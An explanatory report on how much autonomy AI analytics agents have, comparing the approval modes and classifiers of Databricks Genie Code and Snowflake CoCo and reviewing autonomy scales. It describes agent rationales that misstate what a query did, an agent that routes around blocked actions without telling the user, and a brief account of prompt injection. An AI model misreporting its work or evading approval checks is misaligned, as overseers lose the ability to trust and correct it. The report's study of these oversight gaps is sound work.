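# Adjustable autonomy in AI analytics tools: what users can set, and what still needs checking

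## Background: how AI analyses business data, and what there is to review

Business intelligence is the practice of turning a company's records, such as its orders, payments and website visits, into figures that staff can use to make decisions. The records are stored in databases, which consist of tables that look much like spreadsheets. In a table of orders, for example, each row is one order, and the columns hold details such as the customer's number, the date and the amount. Large companies have a great many tables. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has 70,000 datasets.

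To get a figure out of a database, somebody has to write a query, a request in a formal language that for most business databases is SQL (Structured Query Language). Few managers write SQL, so analysts write the queries for them and put the results on dashboards, which are pages of charts and figures that refresh as new data arrives. Dashboards work well for questions that come up every week but less well for follow-up questions. In Alation's *Is Business Intelligence Truly Dead?*, a 2026 podcast interview, Francois Ajenstat, a former product chief at the dashboard maker Tableau, complains that most dashboards show a number and give the user no way to ask why it is down.

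Two analysts may also mean different things by "revenue" if one subtracts refunds and the other does not. Many companies therefore keep a semantic layer, a shared, maintained set of definitions that ties business terms to specific data and formulas. Ajenstat traces the idea to an early vendor, Business Objects, whose product put a translation layer between the business user and the database. Databricks' *What is a semantic layer in business intelligence?* gives the example of "active customer", which a company can define once for every later query to use.

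An analytics agent is an AI system that plans an analysis, writes and runs queries or code, reads the results and reports an answer. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, and takes questions in ordinary language, so a manager can ask it directly instead of going through an analyst. The agent's autonomy level is how much of the task it carries out before a person reviews or approves anything. Some products let the user adjust this level.

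### One question, from asking to acting

In mid-February 2026, the sales director of an imaginary online shop asks an analytics agent, "How many active customers did we have last quarter?"

The agent first has to interpret the words in the question, and "last quarter" can mean more than one period because many retailers do not follow the calendar year. Chewy, an American online pet shop, ends its fiscal year on the Sunday closest to 31 January, so in mid-February 2026 its last quarter was the thirteen weeks from 3 November to 1 February. Suppose the imaginary shop does the same. An agent that assumes calendar quarters will stop counting at 31 December. Somebody has to write such conventions down for the agent. For example, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, gives its own analytics agent the rule that "last month" means the last complete calendar month and not the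 past 30 days. The director could notice the mistake if the answer included start and end dates, but not from the number alone.

"Active" is harder to define because it has no natural meaning in a database. Someone must decide which actions count, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look. Companies define it differently. Chewy counts customers who ordered something, and to whom it shipped a product or provided a service, in the past 364 days. The German fashion retailer Zalando's *Annual Report 2025* counts everyone with at least one order in the past 12 months, even if they returned the goods, but excludes people who cancelled their orders completely. An earlier Zalando glossary included those people too. A newcomer to the business might well assume that last quarter's active customers are the people who bought something in that quarter.

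The choice matters a good deal. Suppose the shop has five groups of 100,000 customers each, and count them at 1 February 2026 under each rule:

| What the customers in the group did | Shipped order in past 364 days | Order in past 12 months, full cancellations left out | Any order in past 12 months | Shipped order within the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order in March 2025, kept | yes | yes | yes | no |
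| Two orders in December, both kept | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One order in December, cancelled before shipping | no | no | yes | no |
| One order on 31 January, shipped on 3 February | no | yes | yes | no |
| One order in mid-November, shipped, then returned | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Active customers | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |

Each of the four totals is correct under its own rule. If the shop has adopted Chewy's rule, the correct total is 300,000. The person best placed to notice any other figure is whoever maintains the definition, probably someone in the finance or data team. The director may not know that there was a choice of rules.

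Once the rule is settled, the agent still has to find the right table. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who spends "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, because only some include logged-out users. In a talk that InfoQ published, a speaker from the same company says that only some tables adjust for fraud, and warns that missing one nuance can put an answer off by an order of magnitude. In the imaginary shop, the agent might pick a table that still contains test orders by the shop's own staff. The engineer who maintains the table would notice this at once, but hardly anyone else would, because the resulting number would look plausible.

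Next the agent writes the query and runs it. A correct one could look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE shipped_date BETWEEN '2025-02-03' AND '2026-02-01';
```

The second line names the table. The third keeps only orders that the shop sent out in the 364 days up to the end of the quarter. The first counts the customers who placed those orders, and the word DISTINCT makes the database count each customer once. Without it, the database counts orders, so the 100,000 people who bought twice in December are counted twice and the result is 400,000. Anyone who reads SQL could catch this mistake in a three-line query, but real queries are longer. The OpenAI speaker showed one of 160 lines and said, "I have no idea if it's wrong or not." Xu and colleagues list common faults, including joins that match one row to many others by mistake and missing values that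 the query does not handle, and note that such faults can make a result wrong without any warning.

The agent may then draw a chart of the past eight quarters. If it starts the vertical axis at 290,000 instead of zero, a dip from 303,000 to 300,000 looks like a steep drop. An attentive reader can notice this distortion because the axis labels show the starting value.

The tool then explains the result in words, and this explanation can differ from the computation. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) describe a written rationale which states that the analysis excluded trial accounts when the query included them, and a summary that names a different region from the one the query returned. Reviewers can find such mismatches only by comparing the text with the query and its output, since reading the text alone is more likely to reassure them.

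So far the agent has changed nothing outside the conversation. Now the director asks it to put the figure on the company dashboard and email a discount voucher to every customer who is not active. Under the shop's rule, that list includes the 100,000 people whose orders of 31 January went out two days after the quarter ended. They are new customers who paid full price, and they would receive an offer meant to win them back. Whoever approves the mailing could notice this if they check who is on the list and not just the wording of the email. Once the emails are sent, the shop would have to rely on customer complaints to discover the problem.

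### Approving an action and reviewing a result

Action approval is a decision on whether the agent may take a step, such as running a query or deleting a table. Suppose the agent asks for permission before it runs the query. The director checks what the query would do. It would read one table that the director has the right to see, change nothing and cost almost nothing to run, so the director can sensibly approve it.

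Suppose the query lacked the word DISTINCT. It would still be harmless, but it would return 400,000 instead of 300,000. The director would still have been right to let it run, because the decision at the approval stage was about possible damage to the data, and there was no number yet to check. Catching the mistake takes result review, a check on whether the finished number, chart or conclusion is correct.

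An agent may also arrive at the correct 300,000 but then post it in a channel that outside contractors can read, a week before the company publishes its results. Checking the number would reveal no error, so only a decision about whether to post it there could have prevented the disclosure.

The two checks also call for different knowledge. To approve an action, a person needs to know what the step can affect and who may see the data. Access rules can automate part of this check. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent lets people query only tables they already have permission to see. To help users check whether an answer is correct, the agent summarises its assumptions and links to the underlying results. Someone still has to inspect these, and to do it well they must know, for example, how the company defines an active customer.

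An approval mode is a setting for when the agent must stop and ask before it acts. A cautious user who picks the strictest mode may approve twenty queries, checking each one for signs of danger, but never check whether the final figure is right.

Reviewing only the result can miss errors, because a faulty computation can still produce the correct number. Dutta and Moharir call this a correct answer with an invalid trace, where the trace is the record of the steps behind the answer. For example, if the shop adopts Zalando's present rule, the correct total is 400,000. The faulty query, which counts shipped orders, also returns 400,000, because it misses the 100,000 customers whose orders shipped late but counts the December buyers twice. A reviewer who compares the total with last week's dashboard will find an exact match. The two errors will probably not cancel next quarter, so to be worth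 much, a review has to check the query as well as the total.

### Why a wrong number is harder to notice than a crash

Some faults in data analysis stop the work with an error message. If the agent misspells a column name, for example, the database rejects the query. Other faults produce no error. If the agent leaves out a DISTINCT that the query needs, the database still returns a number in the usual format, though it may count duplicates.

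A silent error is a wrong answer that looks plausible, triggers no warning and is used without objection. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, point out that such an error need not interrupt the work, so later steps build on a false result. In one of their examples, an agent trying to place two top-five rankings side by side merges them without a rule for pairing the entries. The database pairs every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produces a well-formed table of 25 rows. A person who opened that table expecting five rows would see the fault immediately, but would not see it if the agent averaged a column and reported only the average.

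Programmers can write tests that state in advance what a piece of code should return for a given input. Analysts mostly cannot do this for a question such as how many customers were active last quarter, because they do not yet know the answer. According to Anthropic, a business question often has a single correct answer from a single correct source, with no deterministic way to prove that an answer is the correct one. Analysts can write tests for questions with known answers, which helps, but passing those tests does not prove that the answer to a new question is correct.

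The director can then judge only whether the figure is plausible. They would object if the agent reported twelve active customers, or forty million, but would accept 400,000 if they vaguely remembered something between three and five hundred thousand. Smaller errors are harder to notice, and a small relative error can still be a large number of people.

An error in Twitter's user count, which did not involve AI, went undiscovered for about three years. In March 2019 the company launched a feature that let people link several accounts and switch between them. A counting mistake then inflated its published number of daily users from the first quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2021, according to the company's own release, which MyJoyOnline reprinted. Silicon Republic gives the excess as 1.4 to 1.9 million users a quarter, which PYMNTS reported was just under 1% of the total. In 2017 Twitter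 had found another miscount that had also lasted three years. Investors followed these headline figures every quarter, whereas a number that an agent produces once, for one manager, will get far less scrutiny.

### Automation bias and calibration

How an answer is presented affects how likely people are to question it. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes employees who ask an agent questions in a workplace chat and get back one or two figures. A dashboard would also have shown trend lines and related measures, which readers could use to roughly check whether a figure makes sense. Without them, people who do not look at the data regularly are likely to accept a confident wrong answer.

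Those readers lack the means to check, but people who have the means do not always use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. For example, a director might copy the agent's figure on to a slide without looking at the dashboard open in the next window. The two problems can be difficult to tell apart from outside, but they need different remedies. More context helps readers who lack the means to check, but it may do little to correct automation bias.

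Calibration is how well the autonomy level a user chooses fits the AI's reliability and the consequences of an error. If the director is merely curious about the number of active customers, it is reasonable to let the agent produce an answer without review. If the same figure is going into a statement to investors, someone should confirm the definition and read the query first, because an error would have more serious consequences even though the agent is just as reliable. The agent also has less room for error when a question maps directly on to a definition in the semantic layer than when it has to search through raw tables. A user can also be too cautious, for example by having an analyst inspect every step of a question whose answer won't affect any decision.

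To calibrate well, the director needs some idea of how often the agent is wrong. The director can learn this from experience, but silent errors distort that experience. A director who has asked fifty questions and never seen a mistake may have received fifty right answers, or forty-five right answers and five wrong ones that nobody caught. Someone would have to recompute a sample of the answers independently to find out which.

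## Product documents: the settings that analytics tools offer

### Golden Analytics and its slider

Golden Analytics, a Seattle start-up, launched a business intelligence product in April 2026. Its publicity centred on letting users decide how much of the work the AI does, an idea that founder Francois Ajenstat, the former Tableau product chief, calls the "slider of autonomy". GeekWire reported that the company had five full-time employees and about a dozen early users at the launch, so most of what outsiders know about the product comes from Ajenstat.

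In an interview with Alation after the launch, Ajenstat called the slider a design principle and said "it's not a physical slider, to be clear." Earlier accounts make it sound like a control on the screen. *The golden rule of AI analytics*, a datadoodle newsletter article that an old friend of Ajenstat's wrote before the launch, described a setting that runs from zero, where the AI merely stands by, to the top, where it does the work while the user watches. On launch day, Techzine quoted Ajenstat as telling users, "The dial is yours."

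In practice, users choose a level of autonomy by what they ask for. They can build a chart by hand, as in older tools, ask for a suggestion and refine it, or ask for a single change. In a demonstration for GeekWire, for example, Ajenstat told the AI to add a region field to a sales chart. Users can also hand over the whole task. In the same demonstration, Ajenstat uploaded a raw file of online sales and had a finished dashboard two clicks later. None of these accounts mentions a setting that carries over between requests, or a point at which the software must wait for a person. Ajenstat suggested to Techzine that users might have the AI run the whole analysis and review it before moving on, but the review would be up to them.

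If the director of the imaginary shop uploads the orders table and gets a dashboard with a box for active customers, the AI has already interpreted the columns and picked a definition of "active" before the director sees the box. Ajenstat told datadoodle that a competent business user should be able to get a working dashboard in under two minutes with "No data team in the room." But in most companies, the data team includes the people who know what "active" means. Ajenstat also promises that the AI's work stays visible, which will help users who know what to look for. The datadoodle article questioned whether a single scale could describe an analysis at all, an objection with a long history in the theory of automation.

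### From a code editor to a data tool

The phrase comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, who used it in his 2025 keynote *Software Is Changing (Again)* at AI Startup School in San Francisco. Karpathy's main example was Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. A programmer can press Tab to accept a suggested completion, Command-K to have the AI change a selected passage, Command-L to have it change a whole file, or Command-I to let it work freely across the entire project. Karpathy advised picking the level based on how complex the task is.

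By this description, Cursor has four commands and no physical slider either. In the newsletter article *Autonomy Sliders*, andrewships tries to define the term and allows for separate steps as well as a continuous scale. Ajenstat has said that Golden began with a search for "a Cursor for data", and Golden's range from manual work to full automation follows the same pattern.

The four levels differ in how much the AI changes before the programmer reviews it. After a change, Cursor displays a "diff", which shows added lines in green and deleted lines in red, and the programmer accepts or rejects it with a keystroke. Karpathy thought this display was very important because an AI can produce a thousand lines of code in an instant, but a person still has to check them for bugs. He therefore works in small steps and talks of keeping the AI "on the leash".

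The equivalent of a diff is less obvious in data analysis. If the AI adds a region field to an existing chart, the user can compare the chart before and after, but a dashboard built from a raw file has no earlier version to compare with. The dashboard also may not show the choices that matter most, such as how an active customer is defined or how returns are treated. Karpathy raised the same problem when he asked what a diff would look like in Photoshop, but he did not answer it. OpenAI's in-house data agent partly addresses the problem by summarising its assumptions with each answer.

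Karpathy also advised the people who make such products to think about how to move the slider themselves and make their software more autonomous over time. A vendor can do this by changing the default, without taking any option away from users.

### Databricks Genie Code

Genie Code is an agent for technical staff from Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and processing company data. It writes and runs code, edits notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) and builds dashboards. Its approval mode lets users decide when the agent must stop and ask, whereas Golden's slider controls how much work they hand over. An analyst could give Genie Code a large task and still require approval for every step.

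When Genie Code needs permission to use a tool, for example to run code or query a table, the user clicks Allow or Skip. According to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*, the same prompt offers four ways to handle later requests:

| Choice in the prompt | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | No advance permission; Genie Code asks at each use | Current chat |
| Allow in current chat | The tool in question | Current chat |
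| Always allow | The tool in question | Every chat |
| Auto-approve (Recommended) | All tools, subject to a check by an AI classifier | Current chat |

A separate settings page sets the mode for all future chats to either Ask first or Auto-approve. Per-tool choices still apply in Ask first mode. If a user once clicked "Always allow" to let a harmless query through, Genie Code can use that tool without asking from then on, even if the user later switches to Ask first.

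Under Auto-approve, a classifier compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It lets the agent run read-only queries, edit the user's own files, write to tables the user owns and run jobs the user has already mentioned. It also allows destructive actions that the user requested, such as deleting a table. If an analyst asks Genie Code to delete a table but types the wrong table's name, the classifier would presumably still allow the deletion, because it matches the request.

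The classifier blocks actions that go further than the request, such as dropping a table the user never mentioned or adding CASCADE to a DROP command, which makes the database also delete everything that depends on the table. It also blocks permission changes, releases to live systems and calls that send data to third parties. When the classifier blocks an action, Genie Code receives the reason and tries another way, for instance a narrower version of the same step. Databricks doesn't mention any prompt to the user at this point, so users who want to know what was blocked probably have to read back through the chat.

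None of these settings checks whether an answer is right. Auto-approve allows the shop's query without DISTINCT because the query only reads data, even though it returns 400,000 customers instead of 300,000. Databricks tells users that they remain responsible for reviewing the results.

Genie Code's default approval setting changed during 2026. According to Microsoft's March documentation for Databricks on Azure, the agent asked for approval before it ran code. The user could allow or decline the request, or extend permission to the rest of the conversation or to all later ones. The agent might also stop between steps until the user clicked Continue or Reject. On 4 June Microsoft (2026) announced Auto-approve as a new option, and every new user now starts in that mode, according to Databricks' current documentation. Someone who never opens the settings may now see no approval prompt, whereas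 in March they would have seen one before the first piece of code ran.

Databricks has warned about Auto-approve from the start, calling it "a productivity feature, not a security boundary". It describes the classifier as a best-effort heuristic that can be wrong in both directions, and advises users to keep the mode off when they work with production data, the live data a business runs on. Most business questions, including the imaginary director's question about active customers, involve production data, so anyone who took the advice literally would have to change the default before doing much ordinary work. Databricks may have in mind only agents that can alter live data, since a read-only query can do little harm, but the default mode also allows writing and deleting.

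Databricks also advises users to review and test AI-generated code before they run it, on the same page that describes Auto-approve as the default. But under Auto-approve, the agent can run code as soon as the classifier allows it, whether or not anyone has read it. Users who want to follow the advice have to change the mode or tell the agent not to run anything.

The product documents show that Databricks chose fewer approval prompts as the default for its users, and there is a reasonable case for that choice. *What's new in Genie Code at Data + AI Summit 2026* (Powell, Oshri and Hutchins, 2026) quotes a consultant at the engineering company Bosch who runs upwards of 15 Genie Code conversations in parallel every day. If each conversation stopped for approval several times, the consultant would spend much of the day clicking Allow and probably wouldn't read the later prompts carefully. Logs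 of how people use approval modes, discussed later in this report, bear on that question.

### Snowflake CoCo

Snowflake, which also sells a platform for storing and querying company data, made the opposite choice for its own agent, CoCo. People can use CoCo in a desktop app, on the command line or in Snowsight, Snowflake's web interface. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes three approval modes for the desktop app: Default Approvals, Auto and Bypass Approvals.

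Snowflake recommends the Default Approvals mode for everyday use. In this mode, CoCo asks before it takes steps that could have side effects, and the user can allow the step once, allow the tool for the session, always allow it, or reject the request. Running SQL counts as using a tool, so the same prompts apply. An approval for SQL applies to the statement on the screen, and CoCo asks again for a statement with a different target. CoCo edits most files without asking and stops only for sensitive ones, such as those that hold passwords or project settings.

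Bypass Approvals removes nearly all the prompts, so CoCo can run any command, edit any file in the project and execute any SQL without asking. Snowflake's main worry is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or a file and the agent follows them when it reads the text. The user could see and refuse the resulting request under Default Approvals, but not under Bypass. Snowflake compares the mode to "running unverified scripts as root", which means giving a stranger's program full control of the computer. CoCo still asks before using a few tools, including those that read the clipboard, which may contain a password.

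Snowflake listed only Default and Bypass in May 2026 and released the third mode, Auto, as a preview on 17 November, according to Snowflake's *All release notes* (2026). Auto approves routine steps, including read-only SQL, and passes everything else to a classifier that compares it with the user's requests. This resembles Databricks' Auto-approve, but users have to switch Auto on themselves. Also, when an action looks risky or does not match the request, CoCo asks the user, whereas Genie Code receives a refusal and tries something else. If the classifier fails or takes too long, CoCo falls back on the ordinary prompt. Snowflake, like Databricks, warns that the mode is not a security boundary.

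Auto is less strict than Bypass about one kind of action: creating or changing an automation, which is a task that runs on a schedule. Bypass is meant to remove prompts, but under both Bypass and Default Approvals, CoCo always asks before taking this action because the automation continues after the chat ends. Since 2 December, Auto, which uses a classifier, has been able to approve the action without asking if it matches the user's intent.

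A mode chosen in CoCo applies to every chat in every project on the same machine until the user changes it. Snowflake suggests using Bypass only for repetitive, well-understood work and switching back as soon as the task is done, but users have to remember to do so. If an analyst at the shop turns on Bypass on Friday to tidy up a test project, it will still be on when they open the live customer tables on Monday. The "Always allow" choices also persist between sessions. The Reset Tool Confirmations command clears them, and Snowflake recommends using it before handing the machine to someone else, but it doesn't change the mode.

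Administrators can limit all of this. Snowflake's *Managed settings* explains how a company can install a file on employees' computers that overrides their choices. The file can block Bypass, which returns anyone using it to Default Approvals. It can also forbid particular tools or commands, or allow only those on a list, and users cannot loosen these rules. If the file is damaged or unreadable, the app switches to a restricted mode that denies actions by default. The desktop app and the command-line version use different names for the tool that runs SQL, so a rule meant to cover both must list both names.

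Snowflake announced further controls in August 2026, and its *Governed AI for Every Builder* (2026) sorts them by level. Company-wide policy sets which actions require approval, profiles set defaults for each team, and a "restricted session scope" limits the SQL that an agent can run. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, this scope can give an agent fewer privileges than the user it works for, but never more. A company could use it to let an agent read the customer tables but change nothing, which would make most decisions about action approval easy.

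### The two menus compared

| | Databricks Genie Code | Snowflake CoCo, desktop app |
|---|---|---|
| Default for a new user | Auto-approve | Default Approvals |
| Scope of the mode | The current chat, or all future chats if set as the default | Every chat in every project on the machine |
| Persistence | Chat-level choices end with the chat; the default mode and "Always allow" carry over to later chats | The mode lasts until the user changes it; "Always allow" lasts until a reset |
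| Who can override the user's choice | Databricks describes no administrator lock on the mode | Administrators can block Bypass, forbid particular tools or allow only those on a list |
| Read-only queries | Prompt under Ask first; run unprompted under Auto-approve | Prompt under Default Approvals; run unprompted under Auto and Bypass |
| An action the classifier objects to | The agent gets the reason and adapts | The user gets a prompt |
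| Check on whether the answer is correct | None in the approval modes | None in the approval modes |

The differences in the table substantially affect protection against damage. A new CoCo user who asks for something dangerous will probably see a prompt, and a company that doesn't trust its employees' judgement can remove their access to the loosest mode. Databricks administrators have some control, because Genie Code can only reach data that the user has permission to see and change. But they have no documented switch that keeps Auto-approve off for staff who work with live data.

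The menus hardly differ in how they affect the accuracy of an answer. If the director's analyst asks CoCo the question about active customers and leaves the settings alone, CoCo will ask for permission to run a query, the analyst will agree, and the result will be 400,000. Genie Code will run the query without asking and return the same 400,000. CoCo's prompt asks only for permission, but it shows the analyst the SQL before it runs, which gives them a chance to notice the missing DISTINCT.

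Both companies have another feature that comes closer to a check on the method. CoCo has a Plan mode, which Snowflake describes as read-only and recommends for confirming the approach before the agent has any effect. Databricks says Genie Code may also draw up a plan for a complex task and ask clarifying questions first. If a plan proposes to count customers with a shipped order in the past 364 days, someone in the finance team can object to that definition before any number exists, but a plan to "count active customers" gives them no definition to check. How useful it is to approve a plan therefore depends on how much of the definition the agent writes into it and whether the reader knows the company's rule.

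### Runs with nobody present

Approval prompts work only if somebody is there to answer them. In the summer of 2026, both companies introduced scheduled runs that happen with nobody watching. Powell and colleagues presented this as a deliberate step from interactive assistance towards autonomous work, in which users review the agent's results when they return.

Databricks released scheduled tasks for Genie Code as a beta on 23 July, according to Databricks' *July 2026* (2026). A user writes a prompt, such as a request to summarise the night's jobs every morning at six, and each run produces a new chat that the user can open afterwards. Databricks' *Genie Code scheduled tasks* states that Auto-approve is always on for these runs and that users cannot turn it off. Auto-approve is also always on when a company builds Genie Code into a job, a chain of automatic steps. This fits poorly with the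 advice to keep Auto-approve off for production data, since companies often use scheduled jobs to process that data. Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs* instead advises users to be deliberate about which production data the prompt can reach. Protection then depends on the wording of the prompt and the permissions of the person who wrote it, rather than on the approval mode.

Jobs can also pass an error from one step to the next. A later task can use Genie Code's final response as the condition for a decision, or as part of the prompt for another agent. The imaginary shop might have Genie Code count active customers every Monday, and have a second task send discount vouchers whenever the count is below 350,000. With the faulty query, the agent would report 400,000 customers when the true figure was 300,000. Every step would run as intended, but the vouchers would not go out and no one would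 see a warning.

Snowflake has two arrangements with opposite rules. In one, automations run in the desktop app on the user's own computer and can stop for approval. Snowflake recommends the Default Approvals setting for overnight runs of these automations. An automation that reaches a prompt will stall until morning, but the company considers that safer than automatically approving a runaway agent's actions. To avoid the stall, users can run a new automation once by hand and approve the tools it needs. SQL approvals apply only to the particular statement, so an agent that words its query differently the next night might still stall.

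The other arrangement became available as a preview on 21 August (Snowflake, *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)*, 2026). These automations run on Snowflake's servers, even when the user's computer is off. They have no permission prompts, so any tool available to a run can act without waiting. In the full guide to the feature, *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)*, Snowflake warns against scheduling destructive or irreversible actions unless the user has deliberately set up the prompt, permissions and connected tools for them. Someone who had read only the advice for the desktop app could easily assume that a hosted run would also pause for permission.

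Hosted runs can produce silent errors that interactive work does not. In Snowflake, the data a person can see depends on their role, and many people have several roles. A hosted run starts with the user's default role and any default secondary roles, not the role that was active when the user created the automation. Snowflake warns that a prompt that works interactively can therefore fail on a schedule or return incomplete results. Suppose an analyst at the shop tests the customer count in a role that covers all of Europe, but their default role covers only Germany. The test gives the right number, but the Monday report counts only German customers, and the figure will look normal to anyone who doesn't remember roughly what it should be.

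A run's status does not show whether such problems occurred. Snowflake counts a run as a success if the agent finished it, and tells users to open the transcript to see what the agent did. In one of its examples, a set-up script fails before the agent starts, so the agent's tools do not work. The agent responds that it cannot do the task, but the task history still records the run as a success. A manager who checked only the status would not discover that the report was never made.

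Snowflake lets every user schedule agent tasks by default. Administrators once had to grant this privilege, but Snowflake changed the default to make it easier to get started. Administrators can still withdraw the privilege and grant it only to selected roles. As with Genie Code's approval mode, the more cautious setting applies only if someone chooses it.

### Tools for business users

The sales director would probably not use Genie Code or CoCo, which are mainly for people who write code. For everyone else, Databricks offers a simpler chat tool called Genie One, and Snowflake offers one called CoWork. Databricks' *Genie Code* directs business users to Genie One if they want to ask questions about data. Genie One can pass a question to Genie Agents, which a company's data team sets up in advance for a particular subject with trusted data, metrics and business rules.

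Genie One's chat and Genie Agents have read-only access to company data, so they can run queries but cannot change or delete anything. An approval prompt before each query would therefore protect very little. The remaining risk is a wrong answer, and the director doesn't control the settings that matter most for preventing one. If the data team has written the shop's definition of an active customer into a Genie Agent, and Genie One sends the question there, the director has a good chance of getting 300,000. If nobody has written the definition down, the director has no setting that would make up for it.

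Both companies let business users turn a question into a regular report. Snowflake (2026) introduced this for CoWork on 6 August. After answering a question, CoWork can offer to send the answer regularly, and the user only has to confirm the timing. CoWork then repeats the question with fresh data and emails a summary with the key metrics and a link to the full report. The chat in Genie works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Chat in Genie* gives the example of a daily briefing on new customer reviews for one shop.

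Such an offer is easy to accept, which is a reason for some care. The director may have asked about active customers out of curiosity and not minded an approximate answer. Once the answer arrives every Monday with the company's key metrics, colleagues will start to quote it, although nobody has checked the definition. Snowflake's announcement also refers to re-running the question, which is not necessarily the same as re-running the query. If the agent writes new SQL each week, it might count shipped orders one Monday and all orders the next, and the director would mistake the difference for a change in the business.

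It would help to have someone who knows the definitions review these answers afterwards, but the tools only partly allow this. According to Databricks, the managers of a Genie Agent can read other users' messages but not their query results. A data specialist could therefore see that the director had asked about active customers, but not the result. Conversations in Genie One are private unless the user shares them. Snowflake says that CoWork users can view reports from their own automations for two months, and that each run uses the permissions of the person who set up the automation.

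On 19 November, Snowflake released a preview of an AI Governance page, where administrators can audit what agents have done across their company's account, which data the agents exposed and how the agents have changed. Snowflake also promises to record, for each call to an outside system, who requested it, what permissions they had, whether the software allowed it and what the result was. Such records would help a company find out how a confidential figure ended up in a channel that contractors can read. They would be less useful for finding a wrong figure, because a query that counts customers twice would still be recorded as a successful query by an authorised user.

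### What vendors do not publish

Documentation is good evidence of which options exist and which apply by default, but not of which ones people choose. Databricks recommends Auto-approve in its menu but advises against it for production data, and its documents don't report how many users turn it off before opening a production table. Databricks and Snowflake also describe their classifiers without stating how often the classifiers approve something they should have blocked, which is the most relevant number for a user choosing a sensible level of autonomy.

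The vendors may know more than they publish. Snowflake has asked customers to report cases in which Auto mode prompted too often, blocked an action they wanted or ran one they expected it to block. All three are errors in action approval, so they don't cover an agent that runs a harmless query and returns the wrong number of active customers.

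## Theory: scales of autonomy and the cost of checking

Engineers developed scales for ranking degrees of automation long before anyone could query a database in plain English. The scales describe how a person and a machine divide a job, and since 2025 several research groups have adapted them to AI agents. They help users describe their options, but choosing well also means comparing the cost of checking an answer with the cost of using a wrong one, which can be written as a single inequality.

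### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the most widely cited scale, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. The table below paraphrases the levels in the form researchers usually quote and applies each one to the imaginary shop's choice of a rule for "active customer".

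| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a rule for "active customer" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst picks a rule alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists every rule it finds in company documents |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent shortlists two rules |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends the 364-day rule |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent applies the rule once the analyst agrees |
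| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | The agent applies the rule unless the analyst objects within a minute |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent applies the rule and names it in the answer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent names the rule only if the analyst asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent mentions the rule only if it rates the choice as unusual |
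| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The analyst can neither learn the rule nor change it |

A single decision is fairly easy to place on this scale, but a whole request is harder because it contains several decisions that may sit at different levels. Under its default setting, Snowflake's CoCo asks before it runs a query, which is level 5. Under Auto-approve, Genie Code, the Databricks agent, runs the same query without asking and then reports the result, which is level 7. But either agent might also choose a rule for what counts as "active" and report only the total, which puts the choice of rule at level 8. An analyst who prefers CoCo's default because it seems more cautious gains control over running the query, but may gain none over the choice of rule, which can move the shop's total anywhere between 200,000 and 500,000.

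### Four stages with a level each

Sheridan later helped to write a model that deals with this problem. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer chooses a level of automation for each stage separately. Suppose the director asks the agent to count the active customers and email a voucher to everyone else. The four stages might then look like this:

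| Stage | In the shop | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Finding the order tables and reading them | High: the agent chooses the tables |
| Information analysis | Applying a rule for "active" and sorting customers by it | High: the agent chooses the rule and writes the query |
| Decision selection | Whether to send vouchers, and to which group | Low: the director has already decided |
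| Action implementation | Sending the emails | Medium: the agent sends them once the director approves |

An approval prompt before the emails go out changes only the fourth stage. Suppose the agent counts a customer as active only if the shop shipped them an order within the quarter. The 100,000 people who bought something in March 2025 then end up on the voucher list, although they are active under the shop's own rule. Even if the director turned off automation of the fourth stage and sent every email by hand, these customers would still get a voucher, because the mistake happened during analysis.

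Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by how it affects people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision were secondary criteria. An analytics vendor that followed this advice would ask whether a setting still lets the analyst notice a wrong rule, as well as how many clicks it saves.

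Four stages are still few for data analysis. Picking the rule, removing duplicates and choosing the date range all belong to the analysis stage, and a user might want to check only one of them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, also agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models like this one, which are based on human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They note a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. The four stages are therefore a useful checklist of places where a person could step in, but a designer shouldn't rely on them to predict how well the person will do.

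### The L0 to L5 scale for data agents

*A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) proposed an autonomy scale for data work, modeled on the J3016 standard for vehicles. The Society of Automotive Engineers introduced J3016 because "self-driving" had come to cover everything from driver assistance to nearly independent cars. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the survey, argue that "data agent" is similarly broad, since people apply it both to chatbots that draft a query and to systems that run an entire analysis. A user who doesn't know which kind they have may trust it too little and reject good answers, or trust it too much and rely on bad ones.

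The scale separates designing a pipeline, the series of steps that leads to an answer, from carrying it out. At L0 the shop's analyst does both. At L1 a chatbot with no access to the database writes a query for the analyst, who runs it and checks the result. An L2 agent can access the database, so it runs the query, reads any error message and tries again, but a person still designs the pipeline. At L3 the agent designs the pipeline too, under a person's supervision. When the director asks for a number, the agent works out which tables to search, how to clean them and what to compute.

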